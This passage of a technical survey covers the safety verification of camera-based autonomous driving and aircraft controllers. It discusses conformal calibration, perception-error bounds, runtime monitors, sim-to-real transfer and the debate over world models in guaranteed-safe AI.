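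To limit the chance of a miss to 1% per drive using the union bound, the probability of a miss on each image can be at most 0.000042. That takes at least 23,799 calibration images, and $d$ would then be the largest distance among them.

Calibrating on whole drives is often better. The engineer records the largest distance in each of 999 drives and takes the 990th smallest as $d$. A new drive then stays within $d$ at every step with probability at least 99%, regardless of how the misses cluster. This requires more data, because each drive counts only once, and a larger $d$, because it has to cover the worst frame of nearly every drive. The 90 CARLA drives that Akinwande and colleagues kept out of training would be enough for $a = 0.05$, with the 87th smallest value as $d$, provided none of them influenced the choice of model.

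Akinwande and colleagues also collected those recordings with a controller that received the true state, not an estimate from the camera image. Errors in such estimates may take the car to positions that the recordings never contain. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by recording trajectories with the perception network in the loop.

### Bounding the perception error instead

Many controllers use only one or two numbers from each image, such as the car's offset from the centre of the lane. Only the error in these numbers matters for the safety of the closed loop. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes perception contracts, which are limits on this error tight enough to prove the closed loop safe. The proof needs neither an image generator nor an analysis of the perception network, so the network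 can be any size.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) works backwards from the error the controller can tolerate. It divides the states into cells and fits a linear formula to the network's typical estimate in each cell, because the network often errs in the same direction. An optimiser then finds the estimate closest to this typical value that would lead to a violation. All nearer estimates are safe and form a ball of allowed estimates. The program checker CBMC confirms the result on C code for the controller and the vehicle's motion.

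In a simple case, the tolerance can be worked out by hand. Let a car be $x$ metres from the centre of its lane, and let the perception error be $v$. If the controller corrects half of the estimated offset, the next offset is

$$x' = x - 0.5\,(x+v) = 0.5\,x - 0.5\,v.$$

If the car must never move further from the centre, the controller can tolerate any error up to $|v| = |x|$. That is 1 metre when the car is 1 metre from the centre, 10 centimetres when it is 10 centimetres away, and zero at the centre. If the car only has to stay within 1.2 metres of the centre, the controller can tolerate an error of 1.2 metres at that limit and more when the car is closer to the centre.

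Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electric car with LaneNet, an existing lane detector. The car could be up to 1.2 metres off-centre and 15 degrees off course, and the images showed three types of road by day and at dawn. In several cells of the finest grid, over 90% of LaneNet's estimates fell inside the ball. Very few did near the centre of the lane, for the reason in the example. They consider this less of a problem because the car is already where it should be. They found the same pattern for a farm robot that uses a ResNet-18 for perception and drives between rows of corn or tobacco.

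They warn against reading these percentages as the probability that the car is safe. The test images were spread evenly over the states and conditions, and nobody had established how often each occurs on a real road. The proof also applies to a car whose estimates always stay inside the ball, but some of LaneNet's estimates fell outside it even in the best cells.

Geng and colleagues base their error limits on the measured errors of a perception network that estimates the car's position in the Mountain Car task from a 400-by-600-pixel image. They trained the network on clear images at different contrasts and tested it on blurred ones, which made it much less accurate at some positions than at others. A single error limit would have to allow for the worst position, so they divide the positions into regions and use conformal prediction to set a separate limit for each. Each trajectory's score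 for a region is its largest error there. If the regions' allowed failure probabilities add up to 5%, the probability that all the limits hold over the whole trajectory is at least 95%.

They used 500 trajectories to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the limits and 2,000 to test them. The table compares the results with those of an earlier method, which sets a limit for each time step instead of for each region. The reachable sets contain every position the car could be in at each of 90 steps, so a smaller total width means a tighter result.

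| Error limits | Total width of reachable sets | Test trajectories within the limits | Hours of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| By time step (best result) | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 |
| By position, 2 regions | 9.50 | 95.2% | 96 |
| By position, 4 regions | 5.25 | 95.2% | 111 |
| By position, 7 regions | 4.36 | 94.8% | 283 |

Using seven regions reduced the total width by about a fifth but took nearly six times as long, because a reachable set that crosses a boundary splits into several cases. The differences in coverage are too small to favour either method. The experiment also shows that calibration can work even when the network performs badly on new images, as long as the calibration images have the same blur.

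For an object detector, the error is often a missed object. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu et al., 2025) represents a detector as an interval Markov decision process, which describes how a system moves between a finite number of states and gives each transition probability as a range instead of one value. A model checker then calculates the lowest probability of staying safe that these ranges allow.

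Cleaveland and colleagues widen the ranges to account for two kinds of uncertainty. The data are limited, so each measured detection rate needs a confidence interval. The rate also changes within a cell. If a detector finds 99% of obstacles at 10 metres and 80% at 20 metres, a model that uses the cell's average overestimates detection at the far end. They estimate this change with logistic regression and prove that the resulting model is conservative with high probability. They tested the method on emergency braking, with an artificial detector and YOLO11, a widely used object detector, in the CARLA simulator. Their safety estimates were conservative in these tests, while those of simpler methods were not.

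Models of perception error work with LaneNet and YOLO11, which are much larger than the networks in most image-based proofs. But their assumptions about the network come entirely from samples. If the network fails badly on a rare pattern of shadows that no sample contains, the error limit won't reflect the failure. A verifier that works through a generator would find it, provided the generator can produce that pattern.

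### When conditions change

Calibration describes the conditions in which the data was collected. Peper and colleagues propose a way to check an existing safety result before a system moves to a new environment. They build an interval Markov decision process from data in the old environment and use it to calculate a lower bound on the probability of safety. In the new environment, they count the perception errors again and estimate the probability that the new error rates fall within the old ranges.

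For example, suppose the model allows an estimate to be one cell too far to the left in 10% to 20% of cases. If this happens in 15 of 100 new cases, a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives a probability of about 84% that the true rate is in that range. If it happens in 30 of 100, the probability is below 1%.

In the synthetic test, an agent had to reach a waypoint using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. In four tests with unchanged noise, the method gave a confidence between 65% and 78% that the model still applied. In ten tests with a large constant error added, the confidence was 0%, and the agent succeeded in between 3% and 51% of attempts.

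The separation was perfect, but Peper and colleagues left out the difficult cases, smaller shifts, because they couldn't say for certain whether those made the model invalid. The overall confidence is the median over all states, so a model that no longer applies in 40% of the states could still get a high score. They chose the median because the lowest value depends too much on states with little data, but their theorem applies to the more conservative method of using the lowest value.

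A monitor that runs during operation can react to changes that nobody tested in advance. The feature ranges of Cheng and colleagues and the interval images of Yang and Rinard were earlier examples. A monitor could similarly measure how far each camera frame is from the generated set and raise a warning if the distance exceeds $d$.

Such a monitor can miss misleading images because it doesn't have access to the true state, which the camera is there to find in most of these systems. It can only search all states for a match, so the misleading image $(0.2, 0.8)$ would pass with a distance of zero. A second sensor, such as GPS, could narrow the search to states near the true one.

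The calibrated distance may also be too strict for this use. With $a = 0.01$ and 20 frames per second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average, even if conditions hadn't changed. The system also needs a safe response to a warning. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one about to land has fewer options.

### From the simulator to the real camera

Most work with generators and error models has used images from a simulator as its "real images". A distance calibrated on images from the CARLA simulator, for example, gives a guarantee only about CARLA's simulated camera.

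The engineer has to calibrate on real images directly, because covering most simulated images doesn't guarantee covering most real ones, even if every real image is close to a simulated one. Suppose every real image is within $e$ of a simulated image from the same state, and 99% of simulated images are within $d$ of a generated one. Fewer than 99% of real images may be within $d + e$ of a generated image, because the simulated images that resemble real ones might all belong to the 1% that are farther than $d$ from every generated image. For instance, the simulator may draw mostly clean roads, while every real road has some dirt on it.

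Hsieh and colleagues say that their data collection would also work on an actual vehicle, at a higher cost. Each real image must be paired with an accurate measurement of the vehicle's state, which could come from a more precise sensor. Errors in this measurement can make a good generator look worse than it is, because the real image is then compared with images generated for the wrong state.

There is little published evidence about transfer. The best example is the event-camera test in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, but its subject, a traffic sign with a known shape, is much easier to model than a street. Akinwande and colleagues also cite work by Ward and colleagues (2026) as evidence that failures found in learned world models transfer to real systems. That supports using generators to search for faults, since a fault transfers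 if the generated image that reveals it is realistic enough. It doesn't support the premise of a proof, which is that no relevant real image is missing from the input set.

### The dispute over models of the world

Researchers also disagree about whether a model of the world can support a safety claim for AI systems far more general than a braking controller. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers provide quantitative safety guarantees with three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the model. The paper argues that this approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate. For image networks, the world model consists of the generator and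 the equations of motion.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, so a guarantee about the world can be no better than the model of the world behind it. He doesn't expect precise enough models in the near future for the dangers that worry people most.

Researchers who verify vision systems largely accept that they can't prove their models match reality. Hsieh and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about the sensor, because nobody fully knows how the surroundings affect an image. Cleaveland and colleagues say that earlier perception models often can't be proved conservative with respect to physical reality. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also co-wrote the 2026 paper on stochastic world models, which states that no formal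 guarantee connects its generator to the camera.

Researchers still disagree about whether testing can adequately support the premise that the input set covers real images. There is a good case that it can for a taxiing aircraft, because the state has two variables, the equations of motion are known, and an operator could photograph the runway in many kinds of weather. If the premise were wrong on one day in a hundred, a monitor and the aircraft's low speed would limit the damage.

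The case is weaker where failures must be extremely rare. An engineer using conformal calibration would need at least 999,999 recorded runs to show that at most one braking run in a million leaves the covered set, and all of those runs would have to come from the conditions in which the car will drive. A new type of headlight on other cars could make the recordings out of date. Most developers can't realistically test on this scale, so the rest of the argument would have to come from physical knowledge, such as the range of brightness a lens and sensor can record. Such arguments are harder to make for a learned generator than for a geometric camera model.
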